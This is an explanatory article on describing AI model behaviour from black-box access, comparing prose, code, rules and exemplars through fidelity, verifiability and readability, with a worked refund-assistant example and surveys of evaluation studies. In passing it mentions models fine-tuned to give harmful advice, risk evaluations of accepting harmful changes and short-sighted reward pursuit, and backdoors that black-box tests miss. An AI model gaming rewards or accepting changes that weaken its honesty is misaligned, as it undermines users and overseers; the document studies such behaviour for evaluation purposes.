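# Choosing a description language for model behaviour: prose, code, rules or exemplars

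## What a behaviour description is and how it is judged

A behaviour description specifies which outputs an AI model gives to which inputs. It can be a sentence, such as "This chatbot declines to name a favourite political party", a program that imitates the chatbot, or a page of its real answers with the questions beside them. Companies write such descriptions to find out what a model will do before their customers find out, and outside evaluators write them to record what they saw.

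Many of these writers have black-box access, which means that they can only send inputs to the model and see its outputs. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) calls this typical of most current third-party evaluations. Anyone in that position has to pick a description language, which is the form the description takes. The four main ones are prose (ordinary sentences), code (a program that predicts the model's output for a new input), rules (if-then statements) and exemplars (actual inputs and outputs of the model). The choice matters because a claim that takes four words in one language may take a page in another, or have no equivalent.

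### The model as seen from outside

A large language model writes its reply piece by piece, drawing each piece at random from a set of weighted options, so the same message can get different replies. The behaviour to be described is therefore a function that takes an input and returns a probability distribution over outputs. M(y|x) is the probability that the model M gives output y to input x. A model that always gives the same reply to a given input is the special case in which one output has probability 1.

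An observer with black-box access cannot see M(y|x) and has to estimate it. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, class sampling probabilities as grey-box information, a limited view of the inner workings, and *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) puts log-probabilities in the same class. Garcia-Lorite and Merino (2026), in *A Distributional Framework for Behavioral Characterization and Risk Management*, describe the natural way to make the estimate, which is to fix the prompt and settings, send the prompt N times, each time through a new client with no earlier context, and count the outputs. An output that appears n times has an estimated probability of n/N. The estimate is rough. With 100 repetitions, the estimate for an output with a true probability of 70% will usually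 fall between 61% and 79%, and an output with a probability of one in a thousand will probably not appear.

Counting also requires a decision about which outputs are the same, because two long replies almost never match word for word. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, point out that Llama 3, an open-weight model from Meta, has a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens and that people often ask for replies of 250 tokens, so there are far too many possible replies to tabulate. Garcia-Lorite and Merino sorted replies by hand into groups with the same meaning, and they treat that sorting as a part of the measuring instrument that needs its own validation. Groups can also be too coarse. Gao and colleagues note that a comparison based only on whether answers pass some check can miss differences between two models.

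The model behind an interface can also change without notice. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial endpoints for Llama models and found that 11 had different output distributions from those of the weights Meta had released. A behaviour description made through such an interface therefore describes what one endpoint served on certain dates.

### Fidelity and the query distribution

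For example, an invented refund assistant for an online shop approves claims up to £50, declines those above £100, and approves about 70% of those in between. If a message mentions legal action, the assistant passes it to a human. It writes in a warm, slightly evasive tone. Of every 1,000 messages, 150 fall in the middle band and 2 mention legal action, with no overlap.

Now suppose that someone describes it in one line: it approves claims up to £100 and declines the rest. How good is that description?

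The usual measure is fidelity, which is how closely the outputs that a description predicts match the model's own, over a stated query distribution. The query distribution is the population of inputs over which the description claims to hold, and from which testers draw their test cases. Craven and Shavlik, in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, a paper from the mid-1990s, took the percentage of test examples on which their description, a decision tree, gave the same classification as the neural network. A model with random outputs needs a slightly more general formula. Let D(y|x) be the probability that the description assigns to output y on input x, and let π be the query distribution. Then

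F(D, π) = average, over inputs x drawn from π, of [ 1 − ½ Σ |D(y|x) − M(y|x)| ]

where the sum runs over all outputs y. The half-sum is the total variation distance, one of the measures that Garcia-Lorite and Merino use to compare response distributions. It is 0 when two distributions are identical and 1 when they have no output in common. If the description predicts a single output, the bracket reduces to the probability that the model gives that output. If the model is deterministic as well, F is just Craven and Shavlik's percentage.

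Counting only the decision, not the wording, the one-line description has an agreement of 1 on 848 messages. Agreement is 0.7 on each of the 150 messages in the middle band, because the description predicts approval and the assistant approves 70% of the time. It is 0 on the 2 legal messages. The description's fidelity is the average over all 1,000 messages, (848 + 105 + 0) / 1,000 = 0.953. Its fidelity would be 0.70 on a query distribution made up only of middle-band claims, and 0 on one made up only of messages that mention legal action.

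The same thing happens with real models. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) fitted a linear formula to imitate a neural network that predicts California house prices, and measured fidelity as R², the share of the variation in the network's outputs that the formula reproduces. Fidelity was about 0.65 on both the middle 80% and the top tenth of the income range, but 0.289 on the bottom tenth.

An author can also change the fidelity figure on purpose. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, show that a description covering a smaller region of inputs can be both simpler and more faithful. This is a problem only if the description doesn't state its range. Casper and colleagues warn more generally that black-box results take on the biases of whoever designs the inputs. A fidelity figure therefore means very little without its query distribution. It also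 helps to check which way the scale runs, since *ExplainReduce* (2025) defines fidelity as an average loss, where lower is better.

### Describing, specifying and explaining

A specification sets out what a model should do. Suppose the shop's written policy is to decline every claim above £50, except legal complaints, which go to a human. This policy describes the assistant poorly, since its agreement in the middle band is only 0.3. As a specification it may be sensible, and judged against it, the assistant breaks policy about 105 times in every 1,000 messages. The arithmetic is the same in both uses. Garcia-Lorite and Merino allow the reference distribution to come from outside, as an expected or correct pattern of responses, and apply the same distances to it. A mismatch is a reason to rewrite a description, but when the policy is used as a specification, it is a reason to fix the model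 or reconsider the policy.

People who extracted rules from neural networks found early on that fidelity and accuracy can conflict. Zhou (2004), in *Rule Extraction*, defined fidelity as one minus the probability that the rules and the network disagree, and accuracy as one minus the probability that the rules and the desired function disagree. When the network gets a case wrong, the rules cannot match both the network and the right answer. Zhou concluded that researchers had been pursuing both goals at once and should drop one, depending on whether they wanted a good classifier or an account of the network. In Eshbaugh's figures on medical insurance costs, a linear imitation of a neural network reached a fidelity of 0.92 to the network. Its R² against the true costs was only 0.67, compared with 0.87 for the network and 0.78 for an ordinary linear model fitted without the network. The ordinary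 linear model would therefore have been a better basis than the imitation for an account of what drives insurance costs.

A description of a model's behaviour is different from an explanation of how the model computes. Two refund assistants could both approve 70% of middle-band claims, one by random sampling and the other by a fixed rule based on the second at which the message arrives. A description that gives the 70% approval rate fits both. Casper and colleagues list mechanistic interpretability, the study of a network's internal computation, among the techniques that black-box access rules out.

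There is little evidence so far that seeing a model's internals leads to better descriptions of its behaviour. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra describe models that predict stroke patients' outcomes. For two neural networks, the descriptions had a mean R² of 0.951 when the weights were available and 0.947 through queries alone. These were small networks with 25 inputs, so the result may not carry over to language models. The weights may also matter more for finding odd behaviour than for describing ordinary behaviour. Casper and colleagues cite evidence that black-box methods are unreliable at detecting backdoors and other failures that typical test sets miss.

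### The refund assistant in four languages

In prose, the assistant might look like this:

> The assistant approves refund claims of up to £50 and declines claims above £100. It usually approves claims between those amounts. If a customer mentions legal action, it passes the message to a human. Its tone is warm and slightly evasive.

This description covers every feature of the assistant in some form, but "usually" could mean 60% or 95%, and a reader can't tell which. The author could have written "about 70% of the time", but the language doesn't require it. The description also doesn't specify whether a customer who sends the same claim twice gets a fresh decision.

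As a short program in Python:

```python
import random

def decide(message, amount):
    if "legal action" in message.lower():
        return "pass to a human"
    if amount <= 50:
        return "approve"
    if amount > 100:
        return "decline"
    return "approve" if random.random() < 0.7 else "decline"
```

The 70% and the order of the checks are now exact. The tone is gone, since the program returns a decision and no text. The legal condition is also narrower, because the program checks for only two words and would miss "my solicitor will be in touch". Adding more keywords would cause other errors, since a search for "sue" would also match "issue". The program also needs the amount as a separate number, so somebody has to extract it from the message first.

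As a rule list, to apply from the top down:

1. If the message mentions legal action, pass it to a human.
2. Otherwise, if the claim is £50 or less, approve it.
3. Otherwise, if the claim is above £100, decline it.
4. Otherwise, approve it.

The legal condition has its ordinary meaning back, but someone has to judge whether a message meets it. The tone is missing here too. Because rule 4 has a single outcome, the rules also miss the 45 middle-band claims that the assistant declines in every 1,000 messages. The rules' author could attach a probability to rule 4, which would make the description more like the program.

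As six exemplars:

| Input | Output |
|---|---|
| "My £20 mug arrived cracked." | "Oh, what a shame about the mug! I've sent your £20 back." |
| "The £65 jacket is the wrong size." | "Thanks so much for telling us. Your £65 is on its way." |
| "The £65 jacket is the wrong size." (sent again) | "I do understand, and thank you for your patience. It isn't something we're able to do just now." |
| "My £90 lamp never came." | "How frustrating for you! I've arranged the £90 refund." |
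| "The lining of my £140 coat is torn." | "I'm so sorry about the coat. These things depend on a few factors, and a refund isn't possible at the moment." |
| "I want my £30 back or I'll take legal action." | "Thank you for being so open with me. A colleague will pick this up." |

The exemplars show the tone more clearly than the paragraph does, where "slightly evasive" could mean many things. But they leave the limits uncertain. The assistant might stop approving automatically anywhere from £20 to £65, and might start declining everything anywhere from £90 to £140. The repeated message shows that chance plays a part, but not how large a part. Legal threats make up one exemplar in six but only 2 messages in 1,000, so a reader who treats the exemplars as a representative sample will greatly overestimate how common such threats are.

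### Expressivity, verifiability and readability

Fidelity scores a single description. Three further criteria are useful for comparing languages. Versions of them appear in a 1995 survey by Andrews, Diederich and Tickle, summarised in *Understanding the data*, which compared rule-extraction methods by the expressive power, fidelity and comprehensibility of their rules.

Expressivity is the range of behaviours that a description language can state at all, or at a usable length. The length matters most, because exemplars could in principle capture any behaviour by listing every input with its outputs. *Report Cards* (Yang, Cui and colleagues, 2024), which presents a method for summarising language models in prose, places this kind of list at one end of a scale. A dump of all of a model's answers preserves everything but soon becomes impossible to read. At the other end is a single test score,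 which anyone can read but which leaves out nearly everything.

Verifiability is how far people can test a description's claims against the model by a fixed procedure. The refund program does well on this measure because a tester can run it on logged messages, send the same messages to the assistant, repeat the middle-band ones enough times to estimate a rate, and calculate F. There is no such calculation for "its tone is warm", so testers commonly use an LLM judge, a language model that decides whether a text has a property stated in words. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023), a benchmark for descriptions of black-box functions, uses both methods, running the code descriptions and judging the prose ones with a language model.

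A judge makes prose testable, but the test is only as reliable as the judge. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026) collects known weaknesses, including that judges prefer their own writing and that a highly consistent judge need not agree with people. Raw agreement figures can also make a judge look better than it is. If 95% of the assistant's replies are warm, a judge that marks every reply as warm is right 95% of the time without distinguishing warm replies from others. Statisticians correct for this by subtracting the agreement expected by chance. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) applied such a correction to 21 judge models, and raw agreement was 33 to 41 percentage points higher than the corrected figure for every model.

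Readability is how well people can draw correct predictions from a description. Simulatability is broader and measures how well any reader, human or machine, predicts a model's outputs after seeing the description. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) applies this test to models' explanations of their own answers. It compares an observer's predictions with and without the explanation, and credits the explanation only with the improvement. The comparison matters because a language model acting as the reader can score well while barely using what it has read, as Poché, Jourdan and colleagues found in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026). A machine reader can also succeed with a description that no person could use. Yang and colleagues point out that LLM judges might approve of a summary in Base64, which encodes text as strings of letters and digits, so they also had human volunteers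 rate their summaries.

Many researchers have settled for measuring size instead. Craven and Shavlik, who admitted that comprehensibility is hard to measure, counted the nodes and symbols in their trees and capped each tree at 15 internal nodes. Size is easy to measure, but it is a weak proxy for comprehensibility. The refund program is about as short as the paragraph, yet a shop manager who has never seen Python will understand much less of it.

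A description of the refund assistant can do well on one of the three criteria and badly on another. The paragraph is the easiest version to read and the only one that puts the tone into words, but its fidelity depends on how the reader interprets "usually". A reader who takes it to mean 70% predicts the decisions perfectly, while one who takes it to mean 90% has an agreement of 0.8 in the middle band and 0.970 overall. The rule list gives every reader the same predictions but scores lower, at 0.955. The program can reach 1.000 on decisions if both legal complaints happen to contain the right two words, but it makes no predictions about tone. The exemplars can't be scored until a reader generalises from them. Even checking them one by one is awkward, because a tester who resends the £65 message to confirm the refusal will see it approved seven times in ten.

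Liu and Yang's stroke models show that a description can be easy to verify but hard to read. GPT-6 Astra wrote its descriptions as formulas, sums of simple terms that a program could evaluate on any patient. Over 32 models, these formulas reached a mean R² of 0.976, against 0.959 for formulas that an analyst had fitted. But their median length was 128 terms, while the analyst's formulas had 42. Liu and Yang say that a clinician could not take in such a description at a glance, and that a shorter one would lose some fidelity.

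## Descriptions in prose

Prose lets an author use a concept without defining it. An author can write that a chatbot is apologetic or gives harmful advice because readers already know the words. A program needs either an explicit test for harmfulness or a language model to judge it. The drawback of prose is that readers have to supply their own definitions, and these differ from reader to reader.

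### What sentences can state

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi et al., 2026) compares two ways of describing how one model differs from another, using a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice and the original as the test case. In the simpler method, a language model read pairs of answers and summarised the differences. This method found that the fine-tuned model "provides advice that is unethical, dangerous, or harmful". The other method used a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into recognisable features, to find features that appeared more often in one model's answers. One finding was that the fine-tuned model uses more connecting words, such as "as" and "or", in sentences that encourage harmful actions. Someone deciding whether to offer the model to bank customers needs to know about the harmful advice, but can do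 little with the finding about connecting words.

Prose can also describe behaviour at any level of detail. Kempf and colleagues compared two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite using two methods, which produced different descriptions of the same change. One was that the newer version uses tables to organise information, and the other was that it types more pipes and hyphens, the characters that draw those tables. Similarly, an author could write that the refund assistant "handles refunds cautiously", use the four sentences given earlier, or write a page on each type of product.

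Sentences can also state purposes and beliefs. "It avoids committing the shop to anything in writing" lets a reader predict how the model will respond to a customer who demands a signed admission of fault, a case that a list of conditions may not cover. Such claims are testable. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers infer a belief from some of a model's answers, such as its probability estimates, and use it to predict decisions held out from the data. That belief is a variable in a statistical model, but a tester could treat a sentence about a belief in the same way.

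### Quantifiers, scope and exceptions

The paragraph about the refund assistant used "usually" for a true rate of 70%. *Imprecision and Preferences in Interpretation of Verbal Probabilities in Health* (Andreadis, Chan and colleagues, 2021) pooled studies in which members of the public assigned numbers to such words, and "usually" averaged 75%. A reader who takes it to mean 75% has an agreement of 0.95 on middle-band claims and a fidelity of about 0.99 overall.

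Individual readers interpret frequency words very differently. In the same review, people put "common" anywhere from 10% to 100%, and "rare" anywhere from 0% to 80%. *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science*, a review of this research, reports that each person seems to use such words fairly consistently, but one person's "likely" may start at 50% and another's at 75%. Words for low frequencies can mislead readers more. "Rare" averaged 10%, so if the author writes that the assistant "rarely" passes messages to a human, a typical reader might expect 100 such messages in every 1,000, when the real figure is 2. These were health studies, and people may read the words differently in a shop. Still, there is little reason to prefer words here, since in 10 of the 12 groups that Andreadis and colleagues found, most people wanted numbers, either alone or with words.

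Language models now do much of the testing of prose, but they can interpret words differently from people. Petridis, Pelechrinis and Obradovic (2026), in *How Unlikely Is "Unlikely"?*, asked 19 models to put numbers on eleven probability words. The models ranked the words in the same order as people do, but gave "possible" an average of about 51%, against 37% for people. *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected human readings of 115 expressions and also found that models often attach more confidence to "possible" than people do. A description could therefore pass a test with a model and still mislead the staff who rely on it.

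Numbers don't make a prose description fully precise. For example, suppose Anna and Ben have read the sentence "It approves 70% of claims between £50 and £100" about an assistant that has just refused their friend Priya's £65 claim. Priya sends the same message again, and Anna and Ben try to predict the reply.

Anna thinks that the 70% applies to each message. Every time a middle-band claim arrives, the assistant approves it with probability 0.7, so she predicts approval. Ben thinks that the 70% applies to the claims. The assistant always approves seven in ten of them and always refuses the other three, on some ground that the author left out. Priya's claim must be one of the three, so he predicts another refusal. In the notation used earlier, where x is a claim in the middle band:

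- Anna: M(approve|x) = 0.7 for every x
- Ben: M(approve|x) = 1 for 70% of the x's, and 0 for the rest

Anna is right about this assistant. But for a claim he hasn't seen before, Ben can't tell which group it belongs to, so he also predicts approval with probability 0.7. The two readers therefore get the same fidelity score on any query distribution without repeated messages, so a tester who sends each message once will never discover that Ben has misunderstood. The author could prevent the mistake by adding "and it decides afresh each time".

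Ordinary words cause similar trouble. The description's last rule was that the assistant passes a message to a human if the customer mentions legal action. A customer might write, "I'm hardly going to court over a £30 kettle, but I'd like my money back." A literal reader predicts that this message goes to a human, because it mentions legal action, but a reader who takes "mentions" to mean "threatens" predicts an immediate refund.

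Many descriptions have no quantifier. Linguists call a sentence like "The assistant evades questions" a generic, and people disagree about how broadly it applies. In *Generics in science communication*, Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2026) showed 432 people one-sentence research findings such as "statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". Readers thought the findings applied more broadly in this form than in the past tense or with a hedge. Laypeople read the generics more broadly than most scientists did, and ChatGPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave still higher ratings.

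Authors, meanwhile, may use a generic because a behaviour is distinctive, even if it is uncommon. *Generics and Alternatives* proposes a formula for how assertable the sentence "Gs are f" is:

assertability = P(f | G) − P(f | alternatives to G)

Suppose the refund assistant is evasive in 30% of its replies and other shops' assistants in 5%, while all of them are always polite. The formula gives "the assistant is evasive" a score of 0.25 and "the assistant is polite" a score of 0, although any single reply is much more likely to be polite than evasive. The formula probably gives too little weight to frequency. In an experiment with invented alien groups, *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* (2026) found that a feature's frequency within the group mattered much more than the contrast with another group, though both had an effect.

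Descriptions of real models can include behaviours that are highly distinctive but rare. Kempf and colleagues score each sentence on its frequency, the share of test prompts on which the difference appears, and its accuracy, the share of those cases in which the sentence points to the right model. The sentence about harmful advice had an accuracy of 100% but a frequency of only 3.4%, or 17 of the 500 test prompts. Without the frequency, a reader could easily conclude that the model gives harmful advice most of the time.

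The last gap in prose descriptions is how they handle exceptions. "It approves claims of up to £50" and "it passes legal threats to a human" both apply to a £30 claim with a threat attached, and they give different answers. Most readers will assume that the more specific sentence takes precedence, which is correct here, but they are relying on convention. In the program, the order of the checks determines which rule applies. Prose also gives readers no way to tell whether the author found no other exceptions or didn't look for any.

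### Testing prose through a second reader

Testers check a prose description by giving it to a second reader, usually a language model, and seeing what that reader can do with it, because a computer can't run prose. An early version of this is the summarise-and-score method from *Explaining black box text modules in natural language with language models* (Singh, Hsu and colleagues, 2023). The method describes a "text module", any function f that takes a text and returns a number. For the refund assistant, f could return the probability that a message goes to a human.

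The method begins by running a large set of three-word phrases through f. A language model (GPT-3 at the time) summarises a sample of the phrases with the highest values and proposes five candidate descriptions. For each candidate, it then writes ten short texts that fit the description and ten that don't, and the method runs all of them through f. The score is

average f(texts that fit) − average f(texts that don't fit)

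measured in standard deviations of f. The candidate with the highest score becomes the description.

Singh and colleagues tested this method on 54 artificial modules, each built to respond to a known topic, and recovered the topic in 88% of cases. The rate fell to 67% when the phrases came from an unrelated collection of text, and to 68% when the researchers added noise to the modules' responses. Removing the scoring step lowered the rate for noisy modules further, to 46%. But the method assumes that a short description exists, and it covers only the inputs with the strongest responses. The score also does not penalise descriptions that are too narrow. Messages generated from "threats to sue over a kettle" would all go to a human, so that description could score as well as "any mention of legal action".

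Asking the reader to predict outputs on ordinary inputs avoids that problem. The FIND benchmark's test of prose instead has the reader match a description to outputs. But a reader may be able to predict outputs without the description. Poché and colleagues gave language models only a classification task and the names of the classes, and asked them to predict another model's answers. The other model had got half of the test cases wrong, so a reader who always gave the correct answer would score 0.5. The readers scored above 0.7 on several datasets, so they were reproducing many of the other model's mistakes without any information about it. In one comparison, a description of "dentist" built from words like "teeth" and "D.D.S." did no better than one built from "Scholarship" and "Professor". Poché and colleagues recommend including extra cases that the model gets wrong, since these are where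 its behaviour differs from doing the task well.

Better writing doesn't seem to help a machine reader much either. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) reports that a reader's predictions depended mainly on the information in the text, and that rewriting the evidence behind a model's answers as fluent prose improved them only very slightly.

### Report Cards

The most thorough test of prose descriptions of language models is still Report Cards, by Yang and colleagues. Each card lists one model's strengths and weaknesses on one topic, such as high school physics, in bullet points.

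A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, writes the card over five rounds. In each round, it reads eight quiz questions with the described model's answers and drafts a summary, so it sees 40 answers in total. It adds each new summary to the card, or merges the two texts if the card would become too long. The finished card has at most 768 words. Yang and colleagues also tried giving Claude all of the answers at once, but those summaries tended to be too general and to miss finer points.

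The main test is contrastive accuracy. A guesser, Llama 3.1 405B, receives a three-question quiz, two models' answers to it, and a card for each model, and must match each card to a set of answers. Random guessing gives 0.5. With nine models and both orders of presentation, there were 8,640 trials per topic.

Yang and colleagues compared the cards with two simpler approaches. In one, the guesser gets up to four sample answers from each model instead of the cards. The other uses no description and always matches the better set of quiz answers to the model with the better overall score.

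| Topic | Report Card | A few examples | Always picking the stronger model |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school physics | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| High school mathematics | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| College mathematics | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| High school chemistry | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.70 |
| Machine learning | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| High school world history | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| High school biology | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
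| Risk: accepting changes that make it less helpful, harmless and honest | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| Risk: short-sighted pursuit of reward | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.60 |
| Chinese grammar | 0.78 | 0.82 | not applicable |

On the seven academic topics, the cards did at least as well as the examples, and in physics and chemistry they did much better. The comparison isn't quite fair, since a card draws on 40 answers and the guesser had room for only four examples. More worryingly, the cards' advantage over always picking the stronger model is never more than 0.03, and in biology it is zero. A card with hundreds of words about Newton's laws and electric fields was hardly more useful for telling two models apart than knowing which model is better at physics.

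The cards may contain a lot of accurate detail that the test can't detect, though the academic results don't show that they do. The stronger-model rule uses the answer key, while the guesser has to work out which quiz answers are right. Three questions also give the guesser little chance to use a detail about, say, inclined planes.

On the risk questions, the cards beat the stronger-model rule by 0.18 and 0.20, so they carried information beyond a ranking, but the examples did far better than the cards. Yang and colleagues suspected that the guesser was recognising turns of phrase, such as "As an AI language model", so they ran a de-stylising test. For the academic topics, they had GPT-4 Turbo paraphrase the quiz answers. For the risk topics, they deleted the models' reasoning and kept only the chosen option. The examples lost much more accuracy than the cards, which were then the more accurate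 of the two.

This is good evidence that the examples had been doing better largely because of style. Whether that counts against them depends on what the description is for. Someone who wants to know if a model would agree to a harmful change can ignore its phrasing, but the refund shop cares about phrasing, so a test that removes it leaves out part of the relevant behaviour. Such a test also favours the cards, because their method aims to leave style out.

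A guesser can match cards to answers even if the cards don't describe the models' ability accurately, so Yang and colleagues added a test based on Elo ratings, the system that ranks chess players by their game results. They first rated 17 models on the academic topics by their answers to questions, where a model wins if it is right and its opponent is wrong. They then rated the models from the cards alone, by having a language model read two cards and choose the better model. The card ratings matched the answer ratings more closely than ratings from a few examples did, and more closely than the models' general ratings on Chatbot Arena, a public site where people vote on answers. The card ratings also needed 2 comparisons per pair of models instead of 120. However, a card containing only an accurate grade for its model would do very well on this test, so the test can't show that the cards'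 details are right.

Eighteen volunteers gave 230 sets of ratings, scoring excerpts from the cards for relevance, informativeness and clarity. The averages were above 4 out of 5. But the volunteers saw the model's answer next to the excerpt and never had to predict anything, so the ratings show whether people found the cards clear and apt, not whether they could use them to predict the model's behaviour. Language models given the same instructions agreed only weakly with the volunteers, and hardly at all on clarity.

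Accuracy also depended heavily on the guesser. In a smaller experiment on high school chemistry, contrastive accuracy was 0.78 with Llama 3.1 405B, 0.64 with Llama 3 70B and 0.43 with Llama 3 8B, which is worse than chance. An accuracy score for a prose description therefore depends on both the description and the guesser that reads it.

### Putting differences into words

Someone choosing between two models may only want to know where they differ. *VERBA* (Doda, Javaji and Zhu, 2025) gave a language model a sample of inputs with the outputs of two small classifiers, and asked it to describe the differences. Another language model then used the description and one classifier's outputs on new inputs to predict the other classifier's outputs.

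The main result was an overall accuracy of up to 80%. But in the main experiments the two classifiers disagreed on only 20–25% of cases, so a reader who ignored the description and copied the first classifier's outputs would be right 75–80% of the time. Accuracy on the cases where the classifiers disagree is more informative, because copying always fails there. For decision trees that predict whether someone will donate blood, the best result on those cases was 70%. Guessing at random between the two possible answers would get 50%, so the reader had learned something, though a run without the description would show how much of that came from the description.

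Access to the classifiers' internals made little difference for most types but helped a lot with decision trees. With a written version of the trees' rules, Doda and colleagues raised overall accuracy above 0.9 in some cases. Decision trees are a special case because their internals are already a readable description of their behaviour.

### Describing current models

Outsiders can add much to what model providers publish about their models' behaviour. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that eight of nine providers publish release notes, but only two of the nine explicitly flag safety-relevant changes in behaviour.

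The simplest way to fill the gap would be to ask the models how they behave. *AgentHabit* (2026) tested this on 14 models, including GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, by comparing their answers to a multiple-choice questionnaire with what they did on everyday tasks. A model's most frequent answer matched its most common behaviour 50.9% of the time, against 33.3% for random choice. The best model reached 69.6%, and the worst was barely above chance.

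Outside observation can do better. Kempf and colleagues collected answers from the two versions of Gemini to 1,000 real user prompts and found several undocumented changes. For example, the newer version used more tables. They confirmed this by counting, and found tables in 0.7% of the older version's answers and 13.9% of the newer one's. The same approach failed on a model trained to assume that its user is a woman, because the assumption never appeared in its answers to those prompts.

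In *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026) criticise Report Cards for lacking rigorous statistical validation. A contrastive test scores a whole card at once, so a false sentence can pass if other sentences on the card are useful. Their method tests each sentence separately. A language model reads about 20 pairs of answers, from a model before and after some change, and writes one sentence about the difference. A second language model then scores new answers by how well they fit the sentence, without knowing which version wrote them. The sentence is accepted if the scores separate the two versions after a correction for the number of sentences tested.

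Pope and colleagues measured the separation as AUC, the probability that the scores correctly order a random pair of answers, one from each version. Chance is 0.5. When they changed a model by instructing it to adopt a persona, the average was 0.94. The separation was weaker for real changes. For a Llama model retrained on another model's reasoning, 108 of 135 sentences survived on one set of prompts, with an average of 0.74. For a model with edited facts, 41 survived, with an average of 0.63. A difference of that size can be real but of little use for predicting a single answer.

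A sentence can pass the test without being the right description. In the persona experiment, some of the sentences that passed failed to name the persona, and typically described a related but vaguer trait. They still had an average AUC of 0.90, compared with 0.96 for the sentences that named the persona.

Graders can also be lenient about quantity. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report behaviours they have learned, uses a grading prompt that accepts "multiple times" as a match for "three times". That is reasonable if the aim is to recognise an odd behaviour when it appears. But a grader with those instructions could accept "usually approves" both for an assistant that approves 70% of claims and for one that approves 95%.

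## Descriptions in code

A computer can run a description written in code, so testing it doesn't require a second reader, as testing prose does. The hard part is finding the program.

### From queries to a program

In most recent work, a language model searches for the program. It sends inputs to the black box, writes a program that fits the outputs, and runs both on new inputs. Where their outputs differ, it revises the program and tests again. For the refund assistant, a first attempt might approve every claim up to £100 and decline the rest. If the assistant then hands a human a £30 claim that includes a threat of legal action, the next version needs a check for such threats.

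A revision can also break something that worked before. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang et al., 2026) describes a system in which a language model learns the rules of unfamiliar games by writing programs that predict the effect of each move. After a revision, the model can rerun the program on every move it has seen. Without this check, a revision in one game improved predictions on the current level but cut agreement with the full history from 97.7% to 65.2%. With the check, the final program for that game reproduced 99.6% of the history.

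No general procedure can decide whether two programs agree on every input, so testers have to settle for agreement on a sample. Chan and Cotterell (2026), in *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors*, give the arithmetic. A program that is wrong on a share ε of inputs passes m random tests with probability

(1 − ε)^m

Suppose a program describes the refund assistant correctly, leaving aside the random middle band, except that it has no rule for legal threats and so is wrong on 2 messages in 1,000. It has an 82% chance of passing a test with 100 random messages and a 14% chance of passing one with 1,000. The tester needs about 1,500 messages to bring the chance below 5%.

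The test inputs should also be new. A search that goes through thousands of candidate programs will find some that fit the examples by luck. Chan and Cotterell use a standard bound for this situation. With probability at least 1 − δ, every candidate that matches the target on N random inputs has an error rate of at most

[ln(1/p) + ln(1/δ)] / N

where p is the weight that the candidate had before any evidence came in. Say that p halves with every extra bit of program, N is 1,000 and δ is 0.05. A 100-bit program that fits every example then has an error rate of at most 7.2%. For a 1,000-bit program, which is about two lines of Python, the limit is 70%, so a perfect fit guarantees very little. But if the tester settles on one program first and then draws 1,000 fresh inputs, the ln(1/p) term disappears. A perfect match then limits the error rate to 0.3%, however long the program is.

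### Any mapping, at some length

In *Modeling Others' Minds as Code*, Jha, Huang and colleagues (2025) chose Python for their descriptions partly because it is Turing-complete, meaning it can express any computation a computer can carry out. A language model runs on a computer, so some Python program describes its input-output mapping exactly, including the probabilities.

A program can describe a model's behaviour exactly but be too long to be useful. The model itself is such a program, consisting of a fairly short piece of arithmetic and a table of weights. For a model with 8 billion weights at two bytes each, the table takes up 16 gigabytes. Nobody could learn anything by reading it, and an observer with black-box access couldn't write it down.

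A program that describes a model's behaviour may be no shorter than a full list of the model's answers. There are about a million possible 20-bit inputs (2^20), and a function that returns yes or no can give either answer to each, so there are 2^(2^20) such functions. But there are fewer than 2^L programs shorter than L bits. Most of these functions therefore need a program of about a million bits, which is as long as the list of answers.

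Parts of a trained model's behaviour may follow simple patterns, since the model isn't a random pick from the set of all functions. Jha and colleagues rely on this possibility when they tell their language model to keep its programs short. They cite Ray Solomonoff's theory of induction, which gives shorter programs more weight in advance and guarantees that the total prediction error stays below a limit. But that limit grows with the length of the shortest program that generates the data. If that program is as large as the model, the guarantee is of little use, so researchers have to find out by trying whether a particular behaviour has a short description.

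### FIND

Nobody knows which program correctly describes a real language model's behaviour, so researchers test their methods on functions whose rules they already know. FIND, a 2023 benchmark from Schwettmann and colleagues, contains more than 2,000 such functions.

| Type | Example | Complications | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numeric (1,000 functions) | Absolute value of x | Random noise, two functions combined, a corrupted stretch of inputs, or a small neural network imitating the function | Code |
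| String (1,000) | "apple" → "elppa" | Two operations in a row | Code and prose |
| Entity (140 single, 60 combined) | High values for words about plants | Responds to either of two topics | Prose |
| Relation | Country → capital city | Returns "undefined" for one group, such as countries in Asia | Prose |

The numeric and string functions are ordinary scripts. For the other two types, the language model Vicuna-13B produces the outputs by following an instruction, so these functions are a little closer to the behaviour of a real model.

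An agent built on GPT-4 or another language model could call a function on any inputs it chose before describing the function. For numeric functions, Schwettmann and colleagues accepted the agent's code if its mean squared error on inputs between −128 and 128 was less than a tenth of the function's mean square. For string functions, they ran the code on ten test inputs and counted only exact matches.

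An evaluator, a version of Vicuna trained for the task, tested the prose descriptions. Ten times for each function, it read the description and three input-output pairs, one from the function itself and two from other functions of the same type, and had to choose the pair that fitted the description.

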